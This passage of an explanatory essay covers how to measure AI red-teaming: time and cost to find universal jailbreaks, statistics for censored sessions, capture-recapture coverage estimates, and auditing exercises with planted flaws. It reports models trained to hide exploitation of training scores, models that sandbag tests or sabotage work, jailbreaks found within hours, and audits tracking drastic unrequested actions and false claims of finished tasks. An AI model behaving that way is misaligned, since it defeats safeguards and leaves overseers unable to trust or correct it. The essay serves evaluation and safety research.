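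FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to OpenAI, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own tests, often within hours. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks and see information that outsiders can't, including the reasoning of the model that monitors for harmful content. They also reported their attacks to OpenAI, which worked to block them before the model launched and FAR.AI tested it. The institute still expected further testing to find similar attacks. A buyer who saw only the entry of over $14,200 could easily misjudge how long the model would withstand a skilled team.

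### Hours in developers' reports

To calculate hours per finding, a reader needs the total hours and the number of findings, and developers don't always give both. OpenAI says four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for over a month, starting on 3 June 2026, but its account of their work doesn't include the hours they spent or the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about eighty years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. It describes only the best attack, which initially solved 10 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards switched on. After further changes to the safeguards, the same attack solved none. That is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with this attack, but the amount of computing doesn't show how long the next one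 would take to find.

The Decoder reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. That figure applies to the safeguards before OpenAI updated them several times. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and several kinds of red teaming. Knowing how long comparable testers took to break each model would help readers judge how large the improvement is.

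Other developers publish a large total of testing hours. Timm and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor a model's conversations for harmful content. Its title describes a defence "across thousands of hours of red teaming". Readers can interpret such a total only if they know how many failures occurred in that time and how many hours each tester worked.

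### Sessions that end without a failure

Suppose Owen wants to know how hard it is to get the pharmacy's agent to reveal another customer's order. He recruits ten testers and randomly assigns five to release A and five to release B. Each tester has up to eight hours and stops as soon as they succeed.

On release A, four testers succeed, after 1, 2, 2 and 5 hours, and the fifth runs out of time at eight hours. On release B, one tester succeeds after 6 hours and the other four run out of time. Statisticians call the unsuccessful sessions censored, because they show only that the tester would have needed more than eight hours to break the system.

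Owen could easily mishandle the sessions in which testers failed to break the release. If he leaves them out, the average time to success is 2.5 hours for release A and 6 hours for release B, a ratio of 2.4. If he counts those testers as succeeding at eight hours, the averages are 3.6 and 7.6 hours, a ratio of 2.1. Both methods make release B look weaker than it is, since four of its five testers never broke it.

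A better method is to count all the hours that testers spent trying, but only the failures that happened.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 | 1 |
| Hours of trying | 1 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 8 = 18 | 6 + (4 × 8) = 38 |
| Failures per hour | 4/18 = 0.22 | 1/38 = 0.026 |
| Hours per failure | 4.5 | 38 |

Release A now appears to fail about 8.4 times as often per hour, but this estimate rests on only five failures. If the releases were equally hard to break, each failure would have an 18 in 56 chance of coming from release A, because 18 of the 56 hours went into testing it. At least four of the five failures would then come from release A about 4 percent of the time. A 95 percent interval leaves out only 2.5 percent at each end, so it still just includes equal difficulty.

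The full interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 400, so release A might be slightly harder to break than release B or hundreds of times easier. This calculation treats the hours as fixed in advance, which is only approximately right when testers stop at a failure. Another common approximation gives 0.9 to 76. The upper limit is very uncertain because it depends on a single failure of release B.

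Owen needs more failures to narrow the interval. With 50 testers per release and the same proportions, he would have 40 failures in 180 hours and 10 in 380. The ratio would still be 8.4, but the interval would run from about 4 to 17. The testing would take 560 hours, or 70 eight-hour days.

Shorter sessions would make the systems even harder to compare. If Owen had used the ninety-minute sessions that Bach recommended for managing testers, he would have seen one failure of release A and none of release B. To compare systems that take hours to break, he has to give testers hours to work, probably by letting each one continue the same search over several sessions.

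The hours spent testing provide some information even when nobody breaks the system. If testers find failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This chance falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3, so finding none gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*T*. If five testers each spend eight hours without finding a failure, the upper limit is 3/40 per hour, or about one failure every 13 hours. Ruling out a rate of one failure every 100 hours would take about 300 hours of testing without a failure.

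Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. They derive their $14,200 figure from a limit of this kind. Because it is a limit on the average cost, a lucky attacker could pay much less. If attackers spent $14,200 on average and every dollar were equally likely to bring success, about 39 percent would succeed before spending half that amount.

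All these calculations assume that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, which is rarely exactly true. A tester may start with known attacks, which work quickly or not at all, and then make little progress for hours before working out how the safeguards behave.

Differences between testers cause a similar problem. Suppose half of a group of ten always break a system in two hours and the other half never do. With an eight-hour limit, the group finds five failures in 50 hours of testing, or one every 10 hours. With a forty-hour limit, it finds five failures in 210 hours, or one every 42. The system looks about four times as strong only because the longer limit adds hours from the testers who never break it.

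Testing for 3,000 hours without a failure could mean that 300 people each tried for ten hours or that 30 people each tried for a hundred. If nearly all failures take one person at least fifty hours to find, only the smaller group had much chance of finding one.

Owen should therefore publish each tester's time and the time limit, as well as the rate. He can also report simpler results that don't assume a constant rate, such as that four of five testers broke release A within eight hours, while one of five broke release B. The median time was two hours for release A and more than eight hours for release B.

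The organiser should also discourage testers from giving up early. Bach sensibly let his testers abandon an unproductive charter, but here that would distort the result. If a tester quits after an hour because the system seems too strong, treating the session as ordinarily censored, like one cut short by an unrelated appointment, would make the system look easier to break than it is. The total would leave out the further hours the tester would have spent without success.

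### An hour is not a fixed unit

Even a well-run comparison needs an hour of testing to represent roughly the same work for both systems. The hours in published reports often cover very different kinds of work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, describes four of the UK institute's experts testing a chatbot together. After it refused their request, they used their own software to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. An hour of this testing involves four people, a computer and the time already spent building the software. If the team improves its software, it can break the next model faster even if that model is no weaker.

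The time needed to break a system also depends on the attacker's skill. The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop something like the 7-hour attack. Experts also improve with practice, and OpenAI says its outside testers don't start from scratch with each new model. Davies has seen attackers respond to better defences with more sophisticated attacks. A new release that takes as long to break as the last one may therefore be stronger, because the people attacking it have become more skilled.

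Testers with insider access need fewer hours to break a system. OpenAI says that in an earlier collaboration it gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections so that the testers could examine others separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses before a launch, but it makes the testers' hours a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. Access can also change between tests, and OpenAI described the access it gave its private testers for GPT-5.6 as unprecedented.

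Money may be a less stable unit than it looks, because FAR.AI's figures cover only the cost of using the models and leave out the labour of building the toolkit, which the imagined attacker gets for nothing. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures indicate relative difficulty rather than actual prices. Their report also classes a model's safeguards in a domain as strong if breaking them costs more than $5,000, a sum that would deter a bored teenager but not a well-funded criminal group.

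The effort needed to break a system can also fall suddenly. The expert who spent over 7 hours on the UK institute's second system had to develop a new attack, but anyone given a copy could have used it within minutes. Breaking the first system took 10 minutes, but it might have taken hours a few weeks earlier, before the weakness became public. A reported time to failure therefore needs a date and a statement of whether it includes discovering the attack or only using it. Developers can raise the effort needed again by blocking attacks once they circulate. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public attacks to work less well for this reason, so they adapted the underlying ideas.

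The criteria for a successful attack also vary. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a domain. OpenAI's outside testers had to get forbidden answers on several examples, and the company then tried the attack on longer tasks. The UK institute looks for attacks that produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A team with an easier target will generally report fewer hours. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge how safeguards compare across models.

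### Effort and harm

A system that is easy to break is not necessarily dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the compliance it measured may not indicate risk, because an answer can be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker.

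Testers can separately measure how much of its ability a model keeps under a jailbreak. With blocking switched off, OpenAI ran its best universal jailbreak on the hacking benchmark, and the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, against 83.6 percent without the jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so an attacker who got it past the safeguards would have had nearly full use of the model. An attack that took just as long to find but left the model much less capable would be much less worrying.

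When attackers could use any of several models to cause the same harm, the cheapest one to break matters most, because they can choose between them. This is the best argument for comparing effort across developers, even when the figures are rough. A company that raises the cost of breaking its model from $300 to $14,000 protects the public less if a rival's equally capable model still costs $58 to break.

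The measure is much less useful for failures that need no attacker, such as the pharmacy agent's wrong promises on mixed orders. The time Marta took to find that fault shows how long she took to think of mixed orders. Owen would learn more about the harm by counting the customers who place them.

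## The case for estimating coverage from what testers find in common

Owen may know how long a system withstood attack without knowing how many failures his testers missed. The usual coverage figures don't help much. Session counts like Bach's, and category counts like the one in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, would be the same if the agent had ten more undiscovered faults in areas the testers had already visited.

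A more elaborate kind of coverage figure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. If the testers' prompts have widely varying embeddings, the testing looks broad. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write hostile prompts, rewarding it both for drawing toxic answers and for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. Its prompts were more varied than those from existing methods and at least about as effective. The researchers describe this as greater coverage, but they measured how much the prompts differed from one another and did not estimate what share of the model's failures they had found. They acknowledge that a few very different prompts can score well on diversity and still leave most of the range of possible prompts untested.

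STAR's map of conversations has the same limitation. If Marta asked for a refund on a mixed order in twenty very different ways, her prompts might be far apart in the embedding space even though they all exposed the same fault.

Software researchers have borrowed another approach from biologists, who use it to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count. The biologists trap some animals, mark them and release them, then set the traps again and see how many animals in the second catch have marks. In testing, the failures correspond to the animals, and each tester's work corresponds to a round of trapping. If different testers keep finding the same failures, there are probably few others to find.

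### Two testers

Suppose Ana and Ben test the pharmacy's agent separately. Ana finds 20 failures and Ben finds 15, and 6 failures are on both lists. Ben has found 30 percent of Ana's failures. If he was just as likely to find any other failure, his 15 should be about 30 percent of the total, which would make the total 50:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Ana and Ben have found 29 distinct failures between them, so their coverage is 58 percent and about 21 failures remain to be found. This result depends heavily on how many failures both of them found.

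| Failures on both lists | Distinct failures found | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 32% |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 58% |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 83% |

When the pair have only three failures in common, they have found more failures than in the other two cases but a smaller share of the total.

The main advantage of this method for comparing sessions is that the testers don't have to be equally good. If a weaker tester replaced Ana and found only 10 failures, about 3 of them would be on Ben's list, and the estimate would again be 10 × 15 / 3 = 50. Unlike the number of findings, the estimated total doesn't, in principle, depend on who does the testing, so Owen could compare this year's estimate with one from last year's team.

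An estimate from two testers is very rough. If the agent had 50 failures and Ana and Ben found 20 and 15 of them at random, the overlap would be between three and nine about 97 percent of the time. The estimated total could then be anywhere from 33 to 100.

### Many testers

Suppose Owen uses eight testers, and no tester reports the same failure twice. They log 40 reports of 22 distinct failures. Twelve failures appear in one report each, four in two, and six in three or more.

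Owen can first estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new failure. Of the 40 reports, 12 describe a failure that appears in no other report. Any of these 12 would have been new if it had come last, so a report picked at random to come last would have had a 12 in 40 chance of being new. The chance for the next report is about the same, 30 percent. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

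He can also estimate the total number of failures with a formula called Chao1, which adds to the distinct failures the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

22 + 12² / (2 × 4) = 22 + 144/8 = 40

This puts coverage at 55 percent, with about 18 failures undiscovered. The formula is based on the idea that failures found only once or twice are the best guide to how many have been missed. If many failures appear once and few appear twice, many more probably remain undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) includes a small correction for the number of reports, which lowers Owen's estimate by less than half a failure.

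Böhme also gives a formula for predicting the results of further testing. By this formula, another 40 reports from similar testers should include about nine new failures, which would help Owen decide whether to pay for more testing. Those reports would double the sample, and ecologists advise against predicting further than that.

### How accurate such estimates have been

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that in 1973 Basin proposed comparing two testers' lists. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the idea to software inspections, in which several people read the same document separately and list its faults. The researchers didn't know how many faults the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Their impressions matched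 the estimates, but this is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because inspectors don't know about the faults they missed.

Briand and colleagues ran a stricter test on four requirements documents, each in two versions, with between 15 and 29 known faults. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre had read each version. The researchers combined the professionals' fault lists in different ways to see what smaller teams would have estimated. Most methods tended to underestimate the number of faults. With two or three inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful, and the worst estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number. For teams of four or more, the researchers recommended a method called the jackknife, which allows some faults to be easier to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections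 after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations had recommended the same method, but that the field needed more experience of applying it.

Asking testers to guess what share of the problems they have found may take less work. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors made such guesses about faults, and the median error was zero. Briand and colleagues still wanted an objective estimate, because other people can't easily check a decision based on guesses. Owen could easily ask for such guesses in debriefings and compare them with the calculated figure.

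Researchers who study usability, meaning how easily people can use a product, have a related method. They plot the number of distinct problems found after one tester, two testers and so on. This discovery curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as later testers mostly repeat earlier findings. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula

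Found(*i*) = *N* × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

to data from 11 studies. *N* is the total number of problems, *i* is the number of testers, and λ is the chance that one tester finds an average problem. For Ana and Ben, the same model gives a total of 51, almost the same as the estimate from their overlap.

The average λ was 0.31, at which five testers find 84 percent of the problems, close to the popular rule that five users find 85 percent. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 in these studies, so five testers might find anything from 47 to 99 percent. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the rule covers only problems that affect at least 31 percent of users on a given set of tasks. The failures that worry red teams most are often much rarer than that. The article also says the calculation doesn't suit open-ended exploration, which includes unscripted sessions.

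Nielsen and Landauer also checked how much the estimated total varied with the choice of evaluators. With four evaluators, the standard deviation was 21 percent of the number of problems observed. It fell to 9 percent with six and 5 percent with ten. A stable estimate can still be wrong. In one study, 77 evaluators found 30 problems, but the curve fitted to the results for up to 15 evaluators gave a total of 26.

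Böhme tested Chao1 and Good–Turing on fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. The "species" were the different paths that inputs took through the program's code. In one run on an image library, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, and the estimated total was about 6,400. After a day, the estimate was about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the one-day estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

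Böhme then ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. Nobody knew the true totals, so Böhme used the estimates at 100 hours in their place. The average estimate came within 10 percent of this figure in the first 12 hours for four of the programs, while the other two took 48 hours. For one program, estimated coverage fell from 93 percent at 48 hours to 89 percent at 100, although the fuzzer was still finding new paths. The reliability of these methods in fuzzing remains an open question, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes further tests.

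A fuzzer can try more than 60 million inputs in half a day, while Owen has only 40 reports, so his estimates will probably be much less reliable than Böhme's.

### Planted failures

Another way to check coverage is to plant some faults and see how many the testers find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Mills in 1972. Owen could ask a developer to add ten faults to the test copy of the agent, such as an instruction that lets customers return opened cosmetics. If the testers find 6 of the 10 planted faults and 18 unplanted ones, they have probably found about 60 percent of the unplanted faults too. That would make 18 / 0.6 = 30 unplanted faults, with 12 still undiscovered.

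Planting ten faults gives only a rough estimate. Finding six of the ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 26 to 88 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so the total could be from about 20 to 69.

A bigger problem is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite critics who argue that planted software faults are much easier to find, which would make testing look more thorough than it was. If Owen's testers find 60 percent of planted faults but only 30 percent of real ones, he will estimate from their 18 findings that there are 30 real faults, when there are actually 60. He could reduce this error by putting back real faults that the developers had fixed in earlier releases, much as the researchers in the NASA experiments put real faults back into the documents. Those faults may still be easier to find than average, since somebody has already found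 them.

### Audits of models with a hidden flaw

AI researchers use planted flaws mainly to test their auditing methods. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model for other researchers to use, and two questioning techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model's aim almost never worked on the replica. An auditor's success with one planted flaw may therefore be weak evidence that they would succeed with a slightly different version of it.

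Later exercises used people, AI agents or both. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes one agent that investigated the model from Marks and colleagues, and another that searched test models for a range of planted behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used models that openly sabotaged the company's work. For *AuditBench*, the largest collection, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models.

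| Exercise | Auditors and time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the hidden aim from Marks and colleagues | One AI agent | Found it in 13% of runs |
| The same | Many agents, with their findings combined | Found it in 42% of runs |
| Anthropic, ten planted behaviours | AI agent, with a person reviewing the transcripts | Found 7 of 10 |
| Taylor and colleagues, two underperforming models and three normal ones | Three or four people, 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
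| The same, after permission to train the models | The same team, 80 more person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues, three saboteurs and two normal models | One person with an AI agent's results, up to two hours | Classified 5 of 5 correctly |
| AuditBench, 56 models | AI agent, 16 runs per model with each set of tools | 35.5% with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

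One person correctly sorted five models in no more than two hours, while a team that spent 240 person-hours got most of its ten wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers planted. The saboteurs among the five models made no attempt to hide, while Taylor and colleagues had a second team working to mislead the auditors. These results don't establish a general detection rate for hidden flaws, and Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models were too few to estimate a rate even for the kind of flaw they studied.

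In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the team wrongly accused all three normal models of underperforming on purpose. An exercise in which every model has a planted flaw can't reveal this kind of mistake, so the normal models were an important part of the design.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some planted behaviours were much easier to detect than others. An agent with ordinary chat tools identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the agent also had summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. How hard a planted flaw is to find can therefore depend on the tester. Flaws were also easier to find when the model had learned them from documents describing the behaviour than from examples of it. The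 scoring was fairly lenient, because the agent could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right.

Organisers need to check that the planted flaw works, because if it hardly ever appears, a tester who misses it may not have overlooked anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models with prompts meant to trigger the planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 passed.

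### When the assumptions fail

Calculations based on overlap rest on several assumptions, and a red-team exercise can easily break all of them.

| Assumption | How an exercise can break it | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are equally easy to find | Some are obvious and others need an unusual request | Too low |
| Testers work independently | They swap tips or try the same published attacks | Too low |
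| Testers work independently | They specialise in different areas | Too high |
| The failures stay the same | Developers repair early findings before later testers start | Too high |
| The organiser recognises duplicates | The organiser merges findings that are really different | Too low |
| The organiser recognises duplicates | The organiser counts one failure as several | Too high |
| Every finding is real | The judge accepts some false ones | Usually too high |

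Differences in difficulty can make the estimated total far too low. Suppose an agent has 20 easy failures, each of which a tester has an 80 percent chance of finding, and 80 hard ones with a 5 percent chance each. Two testers working separately would each find about 20 failures, with about 13 in common. The estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31, when the true total is 100. Together the testers would have found about 27 different failures, so they would appear to have covered 88 percent of the total when they had covered 27 percent.

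When some rare failures are rarer than others, the reports don't contain enough information to count them all. Chao designed Chao1 as a lower bound partly for this reason.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that unmet assumptions led to underestimates. To correct for them, they grouped faults by how many inspectors found each one and made a separate estimate for each group, which improved the results. Owen could try this, but splitting 22 failures into groups would leave very few in each.

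Specialists cause the opposite error. The former nurse and the security tester from the first pharmacy example had no findings in common, so Owen would have to divide by zero to use the two-tester formula. Briand and colleagues note that even the models that allow for differences in skill assume a better inspector is better at finding every kind of fault. The nurse was probably better than the security tester at finding wrong doses and worse at finding leaks. Owen would get a more sensible estimate by using several testers who cover the same area.

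Testers also have to keep their findings to themselves until everyone has finished. If Ana tells Ben about mixed orders, he will probably find that fault too, and the larger overlap will lower the estimate of remaining failures. A shared charter can have a similar effect, and the estimate then covers only failures within the charter.

Replays need separate treatment for the same reason. Marta reproduced the mixed-order fault four times, but her session should count as one report of it. If Owen counted every replay, the share of reports describing a failure seen only once would fall, and the next report would seem less likely to describe a new failure.

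Repairs can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the agent has 50 failures, Ana finds 20 of them, and the developers repair 10 of hers before Ben starts. Ben then finds 30 percent of the remaining 40, which is 12, including 3 that Ana also found. The formula gives 20 × 12 / 3 = 80, twice the 40 that remain. Owen should delay repairs until every tester has finished, or give later testers an unrepaired copy. The model's supplier could cause the same problem by changing the model without telling him.

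False findings tend to inflate the estimate because a judge's random mistake is unlikely to appear in two testers' reports. If three of the twelve failures that appeared only once in Owen's log were false, removing them would lower the Chao1 estimate from 40 to 19 + 81/8, or about 29. Briand and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew every fault in their documents in advance.

These errors can partly cancel out, but Owen can't tell whether they have. The inspection studies suggest that estimates are more often too low than too high, at least when the inspectors all read the same document. He can reasonably treat the result as a rough minimum if his testers work separately in the same area, but not if they specialise or if nobody has checked the findings.

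### Deciding when two findings are the same

Briand and colleagues found that two inspectors could notice the same fault in different parts of a document and describe it differently, so two people went through all the lists and merged the duplicates. Merging duplicates matters because the formulas depend heavily on failures that appear only once or twice.

Suppose Owen decides that two of the twelve failures reported once are the same failure. That leaves 21 distinct failures, with ten reported once and five reported twice, and the Chao1 estimate falls from 40 to 21 + 100/10 = 31. If he instead decides that one of the failures reported twice is two different ones, the estimate rises to 23 + 196/6, or about 56. A single judgement can change the estimated number of undiscovered failures from 18 to 10 or 33.

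In ordinary software, two crashes can often be counted as the same fault if one correction to the code prevents both. This rule works for some of the pharmacy's problems, such as a mistake in the refund filter. It is harder to apply to a language model, because retraining can change many behaviours at once, and Owen might merge failures that have little in common. If every new phrasing instead counts as a new failure, nearly every report will be new and the estimated total will be very large.

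Software could merge reports when their embeddings are close enough, but someone has to choose how close. A wrong refund on cough syrup and a wrong refund on a thermometer might have similar embeddings but different causes.

The number of failures in a language model therefore depends partly on which findings count as the same failure. Two teams can compare their estimates only if they use the same rule for deciding this, preferably written before testing starts. For the refund agent, Owen might count two findings as the same if the agent breaks the same part of the returns policy for the same kind of order. Two people could then merge the reports independently, without seeing the testers' names, and Owen could publish the estimate from each version. If the two estimates are 31 and 56, readers will know that a drop from 40 this month to 35 next month is too small to mean much.

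### Use on AI systems

A search of preprints found no study that had applied these estimators to AI red-teaming results, but one search could easily have missed some. The nearest example it found was in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes a set of research tasks for AI systems. One task is to estimate how many different documents a group of sources contains from the overlap between the sources. In one attempt, the AI system named capture-recapture as its method but used a simple scaling calculation. A repaired version produced an estimate that was closer to the true number but still too high.

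Some existing exercises, such as the one at DEF CON in 2024, may have suitable data. Everyone there tested the same model, so the organisers could count how many flaws appeared in one report and how many in two. They would first have to deal with duplicate reports and with participants who worked together. A better test would use a model with many planted flaws, so researchers could compare the estimated total with the true one. The hidden-flaw audits mostly involve one flaw per model, which is enough to measure detection but not to check an estimate of the total.

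Even an accurate total number of failures would not measure risk, because it leaves out how often each failure occurs. The Good–Turing estimate comes closer because it is a probability, but Owen's 30 percent applies only to a tester's next report, so it does not give the risk in a customer's next conversation.

He could get a figure for customers by applying the same formula to a random sample of their conversations. Suppose specialists review 2,000 of these and find six kinds of failure that each occur in only one conversation. The chance that the next conversation contains a kind of failure they haven't seen is then about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3 percent.

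## The case for using AI testers in place of varying human ones

Any comparison of releases needs testers who stay much the same, but human testers change. The former nurse knew more about the pharmacy's chatbot in her second session than in her first, and she may have left by next year. Supporters of AI testers would give her job to a language model working from a written charter. Owen could run that charter a thousand times on each release, each time with a fresh copy of the tester that remembers nothing from earlier runs and doesn't get tired.

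Repeating sessions many times with an AI tester would make the results much more precise. If half of all sessions find a failure, the 95 percent margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten sessions and about 3 points with a thousand. The AI doesn't have to be as good as a person to compare releases. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too high still show whether someone has lost weight, but they would be no use if the error changed with each weighing. The argument for AI testers likewise depends on their errors staying about the same from one release to the next.

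### How an auditing agent works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an open-source tester of this kind in October 2025. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and usually what to look for (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one seed, the user is a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them.

A model called the auditor then acts out the situation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and invents tools for the target to call. When the target calls one, the auditor makes up the result, so the target may open a file that doesn't exist. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another message. It can also write the first words of the target's reply, which an ordinary customer can't do.

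Finally, a judge model picks out the important passages in the transcript and scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 standard dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read.

| Part of a human session | Counterpart in Petri | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Seed instruction | Every run starts from identical wording |
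| Tester | Auditor model, with its own standing instructions | Learns within a run but not between runs |
| Product under test | Target model in a simulated setting | The auditor invents the tools and their results |
| Judge and rubric | Judge model and scoring dimensions | Gives scores instead of a yes or no |
| Session record | Transcript with every abandoned branch | Software records all of it |
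| Debriefing | A researcher reads selected transcripts | Nobody may read the ones with low scores |

Users choose the tool's auditor, target and judge separately, according to its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A full run covers more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours.

People still do much of the exploring. Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so it advises researchers to write detailed seed instructions. It also had to revise the auditor's standing instructions many times, because with early versions the auditor gave up after one refusal or badgered the target. Keeping the tester unchanged therefore means keeping the same standing instructions and tools as well as the same model.

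The simulated setting can also hide failures. Marta caught the refund agent's false claim about a return only because the real order system went down, and a simulated one goes down only if the auditor or the person writing the seed thinks to include an outage. The third version of Petri reduces this problem with an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run tests with the target's real system prompt and its usual surrounding software.

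### Audits in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. With about two sessions per scenario, the audit covers many situations but gives little evidence of how often a model fails in any one of them. The card reports these results separately from its comparisons with other developers' models.

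In later cards, Anthropic uses the audit to rank releases. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this measure, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It later described Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

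Detecting a slight regression is a good example of what AI testers can add, because ten human testers could hardly have done it. The ranking of models within a card is fair if they all faced the same scenarios, auditor and judge. Readers can safely compare scores from different cards only if the setup also stayed the same between them.

Petri's setup changed quickly between public versions. The first results came from 111 seeds and five models, each serving as both auditor and judge. Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reported results from 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, none of them among the original five models. It warned that scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour. Anthropic therefore ran older and newer models through the same new test.

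Anthropic also checked the effect of making the scenarios more realistic. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several became less likely to take drastic action without being asked. The transcripts suggested that some of them had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more routine material. Anyone comparing the old and new scores could have mistaken this for an improvement in the models.

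### How much results vary between runs

An AI tester can start from the same point every time and still do something different. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a deliberately insecure server 100 times each. The server offered three services, and a run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different paths taken | Main reasons for falling short |
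|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Gave up early or ran out of turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | The provider's servers were overloaded |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | Ran out of turns or stopped too soon |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | Stopped too soon |

GPT-4o-mini's runs hardly ever went through the phases of an attack in the same order, even though its instructions and the server stayed the same.

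If someone had compared Gemini with GPT-4o-mini using one run of each, Gemini would have come out ahead only 37 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.44) and GPT-4o-mini 8 percent of the time, with ties in the rest. Erdem concludes that single runs are not enough and recommends at least 30. Even with 30 runs, a measured rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so only large differences will show up.

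An AI tester's performance can also decline over a series of runs, as a tired person's would. Claude exploited one of the services in 84 percent of its first fifty runs but only 54 percent of its last fifty, most likely because Anthropic's servers were overloaded and Erdem's program didn't retry failed calls. An earlier draft of the paper mistakenly described these errors as refusals. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 by accident, while the other models ran at 0.3, so its number of paths isn't comparable with theirs. All four models are weak by current standards, so their success rates are a poor guide to how today's testers would perform. Any model whose results vary still needs repeated runs and a log of technical errors.

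### How much depends on which AI does the testing

Zhang and colleagues kept the target, Kimi K2.6, the same and changed the tester. Seven models took turns as attacker and judge, in all 49 possible pairings. The table gives the average share of tests that the judges counted as failures.

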